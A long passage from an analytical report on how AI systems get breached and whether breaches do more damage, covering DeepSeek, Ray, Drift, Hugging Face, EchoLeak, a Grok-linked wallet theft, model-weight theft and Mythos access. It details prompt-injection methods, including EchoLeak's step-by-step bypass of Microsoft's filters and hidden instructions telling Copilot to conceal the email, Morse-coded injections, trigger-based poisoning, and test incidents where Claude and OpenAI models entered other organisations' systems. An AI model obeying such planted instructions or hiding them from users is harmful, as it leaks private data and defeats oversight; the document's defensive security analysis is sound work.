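Conventional and AI-specific attacks can lead to one another, although the argument so far has treated them separately. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, argue that conventional flaws can serve as entry points for attacks on a model, and that AI weaknesses can make a conventional breach worse. For example, an attacker might use a code injection flaw in a web application to change what the application sends to its model, and then use prompt injection against everyone who relies on the model's answers.

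The three authors, who work at Intel, want defenders to start from an AI system's assets, such as its inputs, training data and weights. For each known flaw, a security team should record what the flaw would let an attacker do to each asset. A hardware specialist who finds a fault that briefly changes numbers in memory can then note that it allows changes to a model's weights, without knowing which attacks on AI that makes possible. Someone else, or a program, can match the notes against a list of known attacks.

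Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues divide read and write access into finer grades. One grade, "contribute", means adding data to something without being able to read the rest. For example, an attacker who controls a tool's description can contribute to a model's input without seeing the user's question. They call this capability "uniquely prevalent, and devastating, for AI", and say it makes prompt injection and some poisoning possible.

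This capability is common outside AI. Anyone who knows an email address can add to a mailbox they can't read, and a website's contact form works the same way. Conventional mail software is designed to store and display such messages, so the sender usually gains nothing by it. That changes when a model reads the mailbox, as the intermediate view would predict.

In one of their examples, an attacker uses an AI weakness to exploit a conventional one. An imaginary agent writes programs in Rust and builds them with Cargo, a standard tool. The attacker publishes a malicious package under the same name as a package in the company's private registry, a trick that worked on PyTorch users in 2022. A crafted prompt then makes the agent add the package to a project without specifying a registry, so Cargo downloads the attacker's version and runs its code with the project's privileges.

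The attacker needs the prompt to get the wrong package into the project, and the loose registry setting to get the code to run. The example is invented, so it can't show how often attackers combine the two. A defender could stop the attack at either point, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend defending both, by forcing Cargo to use the private registry and having a person approve any change to the list of packages.

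## How AI systems have been breached

Records of breaches can partly show whether real attackers manipulate the model or bypass it, which invented examples can't. For each case, we need to know where the attacker got in, which weakness let them in, what they gained, and whether the same attack would have worked without the AI.

One way to test whether a breach depended on AI is to imagine the model replaced with conventional software that does a similar job, such as a search box or a menu of fixed answers, with the servers, accounts and connections unchanged. If the attacker's steps would still work, the weakness is conventional. This test is more useful than imagining that the company never built any AI, because DeepSeek would then have no product to attack. Whether the entry point would have existed without AI is a separate question, and the two answers sometimes differ.

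Researchers who find and report a flaw show that an attack is possible, but not that criminals use it.

### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for its R1 model, and the cloud security firm Wiz checked how well the company protected its servers. Wiz's researchers found about 30 DeepSeek subdomains facing the internet, most of them harmless. They then looked for services on unusual ports, the numbered channels on which a server accepts connections. Two open ports led to a database that required no password. Anyone could run SQL commands on it from a web page.

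One table held more than a million log entries, going back to 6 January, with users' chats, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal services in plain text. Depending on how DeepSeek had configured the database, an attacker might also have been able to read passwords and files from the server. Wiz says its researchers only listed what was there. Fortune (2025) reported that they found the database "within minutes" of starting. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz contacted the company. Wiz doesn't say whether anyone else found the database before its researchers did.

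The attack did not depend on the AI, which affected only what was in the logs. The researchers never sent the model a question, and an online shop that left its order database open would expose its customers in the same way.

Wiz concluded that "the real dangers often come from basic risks", such as databases left open by accident. DeepSeek's database is a good example, but Wiz was looking for exposed servers from the outside. That kind of search can't rule out poisoned training data or a model that follows instructions in strangers' emails. Wiz also sells products that find exposed databases.

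### Computing clusters without a login

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads computing work across many machines. AI companies use it to train and run models. A user submits a job, which can be any command or program, and Ray runs it on the group of machines it manages, called a cluster. Unless somebody adds a login, Ray accepts jobs from anyone who can reach it over the network.

Ray's maintainers say it is meant only for strictly controlled networks, so they don't regard the missing login as a flaw. Security researchers do, and the public register of vulnerabilities lists it as disputed. *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), the entry in the open-source vulnerability database OSV, was still marked as disputed in August 2026. According to the entry, users of newer versions can choose to require a login token.

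Many users connected Ray to the internet anyway. *ShadowRay*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of known attacks, describes a campaign between September 2023 and March 2024 against organisations in education, cryptocurrency, biopharmaceuticals and other sectors. The firm Oligo Security discovered the campaign and reported thousands of compromised servers in *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*.

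*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, by different attackers, that Oligo noticed in November 2025 and that may have begun in September 2024. The attackers sent Ray servers across the internet a job that told each server to contact an address they were watching. If a server did so, the attackers knew it would run strangers' commands. They then submitted a job that counted the processors in that server's cluster, and used Ray's own scheduler to start their software on every machine in the cluster.

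The attackers who broke into Ray clusters mostly wanted the processors, which they used to mine cryptocurrency. To avoid attention, they used only about 60% of a cluster's capacity and named their programs after normal system processes. On some machines, Ray's display showed graphics chips as idle while the miner was using them. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. Rival groups broke into the same clusters, so the attackers wrote scripts that shut down other people's miners.

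The attackers also took credentials for a company's production database. On one server, Lumelsky and Elbaz found 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets that the attackers could access. They say the attackers could have stolen models, but don't show that any were stolen.

Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand during the first campaign. An exposed server has not necessarily been compromised, and some of these are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers. Oligo has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the flaw, because ordinary scanners can't find it and Oligo sells software that detects such attacks as they happen.

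In August 2026, CISA added a different flaw in Ray to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and gave US federal agencies three days to patch Ray or stop using it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains that a malicious website can attack a developer who visits it while running Ray. Ray was meant to refuse requests from browsers, but it recognised them by a label that a web page can change. Keeping Ray off the public internet therefore doesn't prevent the attack, which can reach Ray through the developer's own browser.

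Both flaws are conventional. The first attack would work on any system that runs jobs for anyone who submits them, whether or not the jobs involve AI. Judging by comments left in their code, the attackers probably used a language model to write some of it, but this concerns their tools rather than the target.

AI still changed these companies' attack surfaces. A company that installs Ray for its AI work gains a job interface that it didn't have before, which adds a point to its attack surface under NIST's definition. The case therefore supports the claim that the weaknesses are familiar, but not that their number stays the same.

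### Tokens from a chat service

Drift, owned by Salesloft, is a chat service that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It connects to other software those companies use, most importantly Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and customer records. Drift makes these connections with OAuth tokens, which let one service use an account on another without the password.

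Salesloft hired the Google-owned security firm Mandiant to investigate the theft of these tokens, and published the firm's findings on its *Trust Center*. Between March and June 2025, an intruder used Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, to download code and add a guest user. The intruder later got into Drift's part of Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The intruder then searched the data for more credentials, such as keys to Amazon's cloud and passwords typed into support cases. Tokens for Drift's email connection also gave the intruder access to a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes.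 Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. In September 2025, The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. The actual number of victims could lie anywhere between these two figures.

Nobody has publicly explained how the intruder first got into Salesloft's GitHub account. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* notes that Salesloft didn't disclose this. Mandiant's final summary mentions that the intruder used GitHub access tokens to look for secrets, but not where those tokens came from. The intruder could have exploited an AI weakness at that point, though nothing in the findings suggests it.

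The argument from identity fits this case well because the later steps would have worked without the AI. The intruder had the tokens and didn't need to use the chatbot. If people rather than software had answered the messages on Drift, Drift would still have needed a connection to Salesforce to record who had sent them.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion into the company's systems. The weaknesses involved would be familiar to anyone who runs a website that accepts uploads. The platform lets people share datasets, and its software processes them automatically. Two flaws allowed a malicious dataset to run its own code on one of the processing machines. The intruder then gained wider control of the machine, collected credentials and used them to move into several internal clusters.

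The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered the public models or datasets. When it published the disclosure, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data.

Hugging Face seems to overstate the difference between AI platforms and other services when it describes its data-processing pipeline as the place "where AI platforms are uniquely exposed". Websites that convert documents or resize photographs also run complicated software on strangers' files, and attackers have long looked for flaws in that software. The malicious dataset didn't need to be used for training or to fool a model, and it would have worked equally well against a service that stored datasets for economists.

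The claim is still partly true. AI developers routinely exchange large datasets and models, and some formats let a dataset include its own loading program. A company that starts accepting such datasets gives attackers a new and fairly dangerous entry point. As with Ray, the entry point existed because of AI, but the flaws were conventional, even though the intruder that exploited them was itself an AI agent system.

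### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is different because it depends on what a model does with text. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files, and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from Aim Security's account.

The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions to Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email and follows the instructions. It finds sensitive information that the employee can access and puts it in the web address of an image. When the employee's program tries to load the image, it sends the information to the attacker. Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything, though they do have to use Copilot. Bargury's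 attack on ChatGPT, which Schneier described, also used an image to get data out.

Microsoft had put several obstacles in the way, and the researchers found a way around each of them:

- A filter looked for prompt injections in incoming text. The researchers worded the email as a normal request to its human recipient, and the filter let it through.
- Another filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. It missed links written in a less common format.
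- A link would normally do nothing until the employee clicked on it. An image loads by itself.
- The browser refused to load images from unapproved websites. One of Microsoft's own services was on the approved list and would fetch other addresses on request, so it passed the data on.

Only the first obstacle was a defence against prompt injection. The others had flaws that any web developer would recognise, and Microsoft could have stopped the theft by fixing any one of them. Reddy and Gujral accordingly classify most of the steps using two lists of common risks from the security organisation OWASP, one for language models and one for ordinary web applications.

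Even so, the attack fails without the AI. Advertisers have for years put images in emails to detect when somebody opens the message. But the sender can't make a conventional mail program search the recipient's other files, choose the most sensitive passage and add it to the image's address. That requires software that has access to the files and takes instructions from the email.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which somebody weaponised prompt injection to take data from a system in commercial use. "Weaponised" is misleading, since their own timeline records no use of the attack outside research. Microsoft also said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before it became public. EchoLeak is strong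 evidence that a widely used product had this weakness, but it doesn't show that any damage occurred.

In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, Willison (2025) reports having seen similar attacks on a dozen products, so EchoLeak was not an isolated mistake by Microsoft. He attributes the attacks to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta", in which a system has access to private data, reads text from an attacker and can send data out.

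### A theft by prompt injection

In May 2026, an attacker used prompt injection to steal cryptocurrency worth between $150,000 and $200,000, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The attacker sent a message in Morse code to Grok, an AI assistant, on the social network X. Bankrbot, an AI agent that carries out cryptocurrency transactions, then transferred 3 billion DRB tokens out of a wallet.

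AMBCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that the attacker first used an NFT, a digital certificate of ownership, to unlock permission for the agent to transfer and swap tokens. With that permission active, the AI treated the hidden request as a valid instruction and produced a transfer command. Bankr's software carried it out as a standard transaction, and the attacker sold the tokens.

Giskard (2026), a company that sells tests for AI systems, reports that about 80% of the money was returned after the token's community identified the attacker. The evidence for this case is weaker than for the others because the OECD database's summary is AI-generated and the other details come from a trade publication and a vendor rather than from the companies involved.

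Still, the accounts agree that the attacker got the transfer by writing a message. Morse code may have helped because a language model can translate it, but a filter that looks for suspicious English phrases won't detect them when they are written in Morse code.

The attack would probably have failed without the AI. A conventional payment program accepts a small set of commands and would have rejected the Morse code as an error. It could have made the same transfer only if it accepted commands from strangers, and then the attacker would not have needed to disguise the command. But if an outsider could really turn on transfers with an NFT, the system also had an authorisation flaw that would have been serious in any payment software, and that flaw may have mattered as much as the prompt.

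### The cases compared

| Case | Who did it | Entry point | Weakness | What they gained | Would it work without the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Researchers | Database open to the internet | No password | Access to chats, keys and the whole database | Yes |
| Ray clusters, from 2023 | Criminals | Job interface open to the internet | No login | Computing power, credentials | Yes |
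| Drift, 2025 | A data thief | GitHub account, then Drift's cloud | Unknown at first, then stolen credentials | Customers' Salesforce data, some email | Yes |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | An AI agent system | Uploaded dataset | Processing software ran code from the dataset | Some internal datasets, credentials | Yes |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Researchers | Email | Prompt injection and gaps in web defences | Proof that they could take private data | No |
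| Grok-linked wallet, May 2026 | A thief | Post on X | Prompt injection and, reportedly, loose permissions | Tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000, mostly returned | Probably not |

Four of the six attacks would have worked without a model, including the largest known theft of the six, from Drift's customers. A company can therefore suffer a large breach of its AI systems without anybody attacking its AI. The six are prominent cases, not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are.

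In both attacks that needed a model, the attacker's text arrived through an ordinary channel, an email or a public post. This is consistent with David C's account of prompt injection, which places the new weakness behind an old entry point. Both attacks needed the model to misread that text, but they also needed a conventional weakness, a way for data or money to leave that somebody had left open.

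None of the six cases involved poisoned training data, a backdoored model or a copied model. Attackers have used some of these methods elsewhere, for example against Microsoft's chatbot Tay and through ransomware samples on VirusTotal. But the six cases support the view that AI adds entry points through training less than they support the other two views. The entry points that AI did add, at Hugging Face and in the Ray clusters, were familiar kinds of interfaces and uploads.

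### Evidence from many systems

A few cases can't show what is typical, so some security companies have tried to look at many systems at once. Wiz's *AI is expanding the cloud attack surface* reports that AI brought new services, accounts, data paths and layers of automation into companies' cloud systems. In Wiz's view, these additions mainly multiplied the places where familiar weaknesses can appear, often closer to sensitive data and powerful accounts, rather than creating new categories of risk.

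If weaknesses can appear in more places, as Wiz describes, there are more points to attack, and the attack surface has grown under NIST's definition. These points are also closer to sensitive data, which makes a breach at each one more damaging. In the expected-loss sum, Wiz is describing additional terms with higher damage figures. The weaknesses themselves are of familiar kinds, which people who say that AI changes only the impact could cite as support.

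Wiz's statement is a general judgement, not a count of incidents. Wiz examines many companies' cloud systems, so it is well placed to make this judgement, though it would see fewer flaws that appear only when a model reads a certain text. It also sells tools for finding misconfigured services and excessive permissions, the familiar weaknesses in question.

Rapid7, another security vendor, did a more systematic study of servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which offer tools to agents. Each server's schema describes its tools and the values a model may pass to them. Rapid7 searched public code for projects that use MCP's development kit, discarded those that wouldn't run and examined the schemas of the rest.

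The servers could access files, make web requests, query databases, run local programs, chain tools and perform read-only searches. Programmers have used all of these capabilities for years to automate cloud systems. The ability to run arbitrary code, which would be the most dangerous, was the least common. Rapid7 says the usual problems were weak default settings, excessive permissions and poor handling of input.

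Rapid7's summary ranks the capabilities but doesn't give the number of servers or the share that had each one. The ranking also counts published projects rather than running installations, so a server that one student wrote counts as much as one that ten thousand companies use. A capability that is rare among projects could therefore be common in practice, or the reverse.

Rapid7 found that combinations of servers were more dangerous than single servers. One server that fetches web pages and another that writes files may each be low risk, but an agent connected to both could copy an attacker's text from a page into a configuration file. The six kinds of capability can form 15 pairs, and an agent may have several tools of each kind. In conventional software, a programmer has to write the code that passes data from one tool to another, but an agent may pass it by itself while working on a task.

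Rapid7 deliberately left hostile prompts out of its study, so the results don't show whether prompt injection is a serious problem. This makes it hard to accept the claim, in one of its recommendations, that badly limited tools, such as one that will open any web address, are "far more dangerous than clever prompts". A clever prompt is also one way an attacker would exploit such a tool. Rapid7 concedes in the same article that many insecure AI applications will reach customers anyway, and that their security teams will have to rely on imperfect defences against prompt injection.

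### Counting vulnerabilities by type

Another approach is to sort known vulnerabilities in AI systems into conventional and AI-specific ones and count each group. The result depends heavily on the source of the list. The list of issues from developers of AI projects includes many conventional flaws, because developers report what goes wrong in their code. The researchers who drew a list from AI vendors' policies selected AI-specific vulnerabilities. Neither list records how often attackers succeed with either kind.

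Whether a flaw counts as new also depends on the list used to classify it. Reddy and Gujral file the first step of EchoLeak under "Prompt Injection" in OWASP's list for language models and under "Injection" in its list for web applications, which also covers SQL injection. The same flaw is a new type under the first list and another example of an old type under the second. Conversely, a list of vulnerabilities in AI products would include the second Ray flaw, even though INCIBE classes it as code injection, a conventional weakness. A reported sharp rise in "AI vulnerabilities" could therefore consist entirely of conventional flaws.

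A better way to approach the dispute about attack surfaces is to ask of each vulnerability whether the attack would still work without the AI. This takes much longer than reading the vulnerability's category, because somebody has to work out how the attack works. It also requires judgement in mixed cases such as the Grok-linked wallet, where a reviewer could reasonably blame either the prompt or the permissions.

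### What the records miss

Even careful counts include only attacks that somebody noticed and recorded, and conventional weaknesses are easily overlooked. Attackers were exploiting the disputed Ray flaw, but Oligo Security explains that the dispute kept most scanning tools from reporting it, so many development teams didn't know it affected them.

Incident databases have the reverse problem when they record attacks that may never have happened. OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026) describes a flaw that researchers at Zenity Labs found. An attacker could use a malicious calendar invitation to take control of the browser's AI agent, read the user's files and steal passwords. According to the entry's explanation, this led to "direct harm", but the summary covers only what the researchers discovered and what attackers could have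 done. Anyone counting entries would still count this one the same way as the theft from the wallet.

Attacks on models may also leave fewer traces than other attacks. The intruder who used Drift's tokens deleted the records of some searches, but Salesforce's logs survived, and investigators could publish the network addresses the intruder had used. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion into its systems from more than 17,000 recorded events. In EchoLeak, however, the attacker used the email to tell Copilot not to mention it, and the employee would have seen an answer with what looked like a broken image. A company that keeps no record of what its assistant read would have difficulty working out later why the assistant loaded that image. The effects of a backdoor in a model might look like an ordinary mistake.

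Differences in detection can greatly distort the statistics. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals carry out 100 thefts with stolen tokens and 100 by manipulating a model. If investigators recognise 80 of the thefts with tokens but only 10 of the manipulations, stolen tokens will appear eight times as common in the records. Nobody can correct for this because the real detection rates are unknown.

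Even when every attack is detected, breach records are skewed towards the weaknesses that are quickest to exploit. Suppose a company's customer records are in a database without a password, and its AI assistant would also reveal them to anyone who wrote the right email. An attacker who needs an hour to find the database and a week to perfect the email will choose the database. If most companies are in this position, almost every recorded breach will involve an open database. Once the companies set passwords, the email becomes the quickest way in and more of the recorded breaches will involve prompt injection, even though the assistants have become no easier to fool.

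A lack of past breaches through a route therefore can't show that the route doesn't exist. Past breaches are a fair guide to what attackers will try next month against a company that still has open databases and old tokens. They are a much poorer guide for a company that has dealt with those, because they happened at less careful companies.

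## Whether a breach of an AI system does more damage

People who disagree about how attackers get into AI systems often agree that a successful attack does more harm than one on ordinary software. There are four main reasons to think so: an agent can reach many services, nobody can cancel a stolen copy of a model, a powerful model can harm people outside the company that runs it, and a manipulated model can give wrong answers for months before anyone notices. But breaches did enormous damage before companies had AI assistants, so each reason needs a comparison with ordinary software.

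### Reach

Van Tuyl's argument from identity is mainly about how much an intruder can reach. Someone who takes over an agent that arranges business trips may get an employee's email, calendar, expenses and company card, while an intruder in a conventional booking program would get only the bookings. The theft of Drift's tokens shows how far such connections can extend.

Some ordinary software has had this much reach for years. In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service got into US government networks through network-management software made by SolarWinds, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by the US Government Accountability Office. The attackers planted a backdoor in the software before SolarWinds sent it out, so customers installed the backdoor themselves in a normal update.

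SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received the update. GAO says the attackers then focused on a smaller group of valuable targets, mainly for espionage, and also got into some of Microsoft's cloud platforms. SolarWinds put the number of victims at fewer than 100 customers, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*. But The Record's *Cybersecurity Failings Get Top Billing Among Lawmakers and Federal Watchdogs* quotes the chair of a congressional committee, who spoke of at least nine federal agencies and over 100 companies.

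The SolarWinds software had this reach because its customers had given it the access it needed to monitor other machines. An agent gets its reach the same way, when somebody connects it to the email system or the company card. If a company gave a conventional program the same credentials, a thief who stole them from that program could do the same things with them.

AI may still make wide access more common. Few programs in a company need as much access as network-management software, and the people who run it usually know it is sensitive. An AI assistant becomes more useful with every service it can use, so companies have a reason to give wide access to a program that also reads emails from strangers.

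AI may also save the attacker work. The SolarWinds attackers went after perhaps 1 in 180 of the customers who had installed their backdoor. They may have wanted to avoid attention, but exploring a network also takes skilled people a long time. In EchoLeak, Copilot did the exploring, following instructions in an email to find the most sensitive information available to it. If agents make searching easier, attackers can do more damage with the same credentials. This second effect does come from AI itself, though nobody seems to have measured it.

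### Stolen weights

Anyone who obtains a stolen copy of a model's weights can run the model on their own computers for as long as they like. The company can't disable that copy, whereas it can make a stolen password useless by changing it.

RAND, a US research organisation, studied the theft of AI model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It focused on weights because they contain the result of everything that went into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a stolen model would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but might be able to work this out from the weights.

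RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. They include exploiting unpatched software, guessing passwords, bribing employees, tampering with a supplier's equipment and breaking in with weapons. Only five are in the category for attacks specific to AI:

- exploiting flaws in machine-learning software
- tampering with the machine-learning supply chain
- using a prompt to make a system run code
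- model extraction
- distillation, which means training another model on the answers of the first

The other 33 are conventional, and RAND expects most security experts to find a majority of the list familiar. The number should arguably be higher, because flaws in machine-learning software are often ordinary bugs, as they were in Ray. This is good evidence for the view that only the impact differs, since the ways to steal this new kind of asset are mostly old.

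However, the count doesn't show how likely each method is, because a military takeover of the building counts as much as a stolen password. RAND also left out training-data poisoning and most prompt injection, because they seldom help anyone steal weights, so the list doesn't show what share of all attacks on AI systems is conventional. The experts agreed that they were very unsure how feasible the AI-specific methods were.

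Conventional thefts can be just as permanent. Salesloft and Salesforce stopped the thief from taking more customer records by revoking Drift's tokens, but they couldn't get back the ones already taken. Stolen source code, medical histories and industrial designs can't be recalled either. The closest comparison is probably pirated software, which also runs without its maker's permission or knowledge.

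Unlike pirating a word processor, stealing an AI model removes some of the maker's safeguards against misuse. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to refuse harmful requests, runs separate classifiers to detect misuse, and investigates suspicious accounts afterwards. Only the refusals are in the model's weights, so a thief who runs the model elsewhere avoids the classifiers and investigations, and can then retrain the model to refuse less.

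RAND, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, noted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It also noted that defenders have an advantage because the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Copying one terabyte over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, which gives a company some chance of noticing, whereas a password can be copied almost instantly.

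In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) have since applied RAND's method to the techniques and know-how used to build models. They list 44 ways to obtain these secrets, most carried over from the earlier list, and again classify five as specific to AI. One of the five is an internal coding assistant that reveals confidential work to an employee who shouldn't see it. The experts they consulted worried most about people, including employees who give too much away in conversation.

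They say that stolen weights give a thief a ready-to-use capability, while stolen know-how helps only someone with the computing power and staff to apply it. But know-how can improve several generations of models, so some of it may be worth more than any one model. An AI company's most damaging theft may therefore happen when somebody repeats an idea in conversation, a risk that companies with trade secrets have always faced.

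Stolen weights also lose value with time, even though the theft itself is permanent. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years after a theft, a competitor could train an equally good model with an eighth of the original computing power.

Developers have said little publicly about how they protect weights. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and encrypted the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Encryption makes a copied file useless to a thief without the key, but OpenAI still has to decrypt the weights somewhere to run the model. Encryption also doesn't stop anyone from copying a model through queries, which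 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

### Harm to people outside the company

In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Earlier models had reached the level below, "High". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is rated "Critical" if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

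OpenAI based the rating on automated tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. During the expert assessments, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user of an operating system administrator rights.

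These are OpenAI's own results, and the company benefits if people think its model is powerful. But the rating also had drawbacks for OpenAI, which delayed parts of Astra's development and release. At launch, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports a warning that the safeguards might also block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

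Anthropic also has such a model, Mythos. A US official said it had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during an authorised test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

If outsiders got hold of a model like this, most of the harm could fall on people who have nothing to do with its developer. A hospital might lose its records because somebody broke into an AI company and used its model to find a flaw in the hospital's software. The AI company's expected losses would include the hospital's loss only to the extent that the company had to pay damages. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on protecting such a model.

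#### The unauthorised use of Mythos

Something like the first half of this happened in April 2026, when members of a private Discord channel began using Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected companies because it considered Mythos powerful enough to enable dangerous attacks.

The group used conventional methods. Hackers had earlier stolen data from Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training material, after a compromise of an open-source tool called LiteLLM. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group learned from this data how Anthropic named the locations of its models. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* explains that the group guessed Mythos's location and got in with the credentials of a member who worked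 for an Anthropic contractor. Both articles rely on Bloomberg's reporting.

The breach did little damage, because the group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and Anthropic found no sign that they had reached its core systems. Other people could have done serious harm with the same access, though Anthropic could cut the group off because they could only use the model and did not have its weights. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed a security executive who thought such a leak was almost inevitable, because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access.

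Other incidents show that capable models can harm outsiders when their safeguards are off. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. A set-up mistake had connected the Claude models to the internet. No attacker had taken control of the models, so these weren't breaches of an AI system in the usual sense, but a thief running a stolen model would have the same safeguards switched off.

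#### Stolen hacking tools

Conventional breaches have also harmed outsiders, as the SolarWinds breach harmed the company's customers. The theft of hacking tools is a better comparison for a breach that gives the attacker a new capability. RAND lists US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security, and one report it cites is about a collection of CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks said it had obtained. Anyone who gets such a tool can use it against people who never dealt with the CIA.

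A hacking tool usually depends on particular flaws and stops working on any system where they have been fixed. A model that finds flaws can look for others, so it becomes less useful to an attacker only as the flaws it can find become scarce. That may happen faster if defenders use similar models. Mozilla, for instance, used Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser.

This greater harm comes from AI itself, but few organisations face it, mainly developers and those they trust with restricted models. Someone who hijacks a hotel's booking assistant gets the use of a model that anyone can rent for a small fee. They could run up the hotel's bill and perhaps hide behind its account, but they wouldn't gain a capability they couldn't get elsewhere.

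The same applies to help with weapons. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that researchers have warned that some techniques could help people without expertise develop dangerous capabilities, and that cheap methods of adjusting a finished model deserve particular attention. This concern is about what could happen, and no recorded breach comparable even to the Mythos case supports it.

### Silent corruption

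A manipulated model may still work well except on the answers the attacker cares about. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading AI companies increasingly worry that someone could poison training data so that a model collects or sends out the company's secrets when it encounters a trigger.

A breach of conventional software can also go unnoticed for a long time. The SolarWinds campaign began in early 2020, but the security firm FireEye detected an intrusion only in November, and CISA first alerted federal agencies in December. The Washington Times (2021) reported concern that the government might never have found the intrusion on its own. More than a year later, SC Magazine quoted GAO as saying that the attackers might still have undiscovered access to some networks. The backdoor escaped notice because the software kept doing what customers had bought it for,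 and a poisoned model might escape notice for the same reason.

Wrong answers caused by an attack on an AI system can be hard for an investigator to tell from the system's ordinary errors. In an invented example, a lender makes 10,000 loans a month, and about 300 normally go unpaid. Chance alone makes this number vary by around 17 from month to month. An attacker poisons the lender's model so that it approves anyone who names a certain employer, then takes out 20 loans a month in false names. The number of unpaid loans rises to about 320, which looks like a slightly bad month. At £5,000 per loan, the lender loses £100,000 a month, or £1 million if it takes ten months to notice.

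Suppose the attacker had instead tampered with a lending program that used written rules. The unpaid loans would be no easier to spot in the totals. But an auditor who picked out one of the 20 could apply the rules by hand, find that the lender should have refused the loan, and conclude that something was wrong with the program. A learned model has no written rules to apply. If the auditor runs the application through the model again, it will approve the loan again, and the approval may be an ordinary error rather than a result of tampering.

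This helps an attacker hide, and it comes from AI itself, or at least from any method that learns its judgements from examples. Lenders used statistical scoring long before language models, and a bribed loan officer can also pass off a crooked decision as a mistake. An analyst might find the fraud by sorting the unpaid loans by employer, since all 20 borrowers name the same one, but would first have to think of sorting them that way.

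Little damage from silent corruption has been recorded, though successful attacks of this kind may go unnoticed. The loss also depends on how much authority people give the model. An attacker can steal less from a lender that has an employee check each large loan, provided the employee does more than accept the model's recommendation.

### When both the chance and the damage rise

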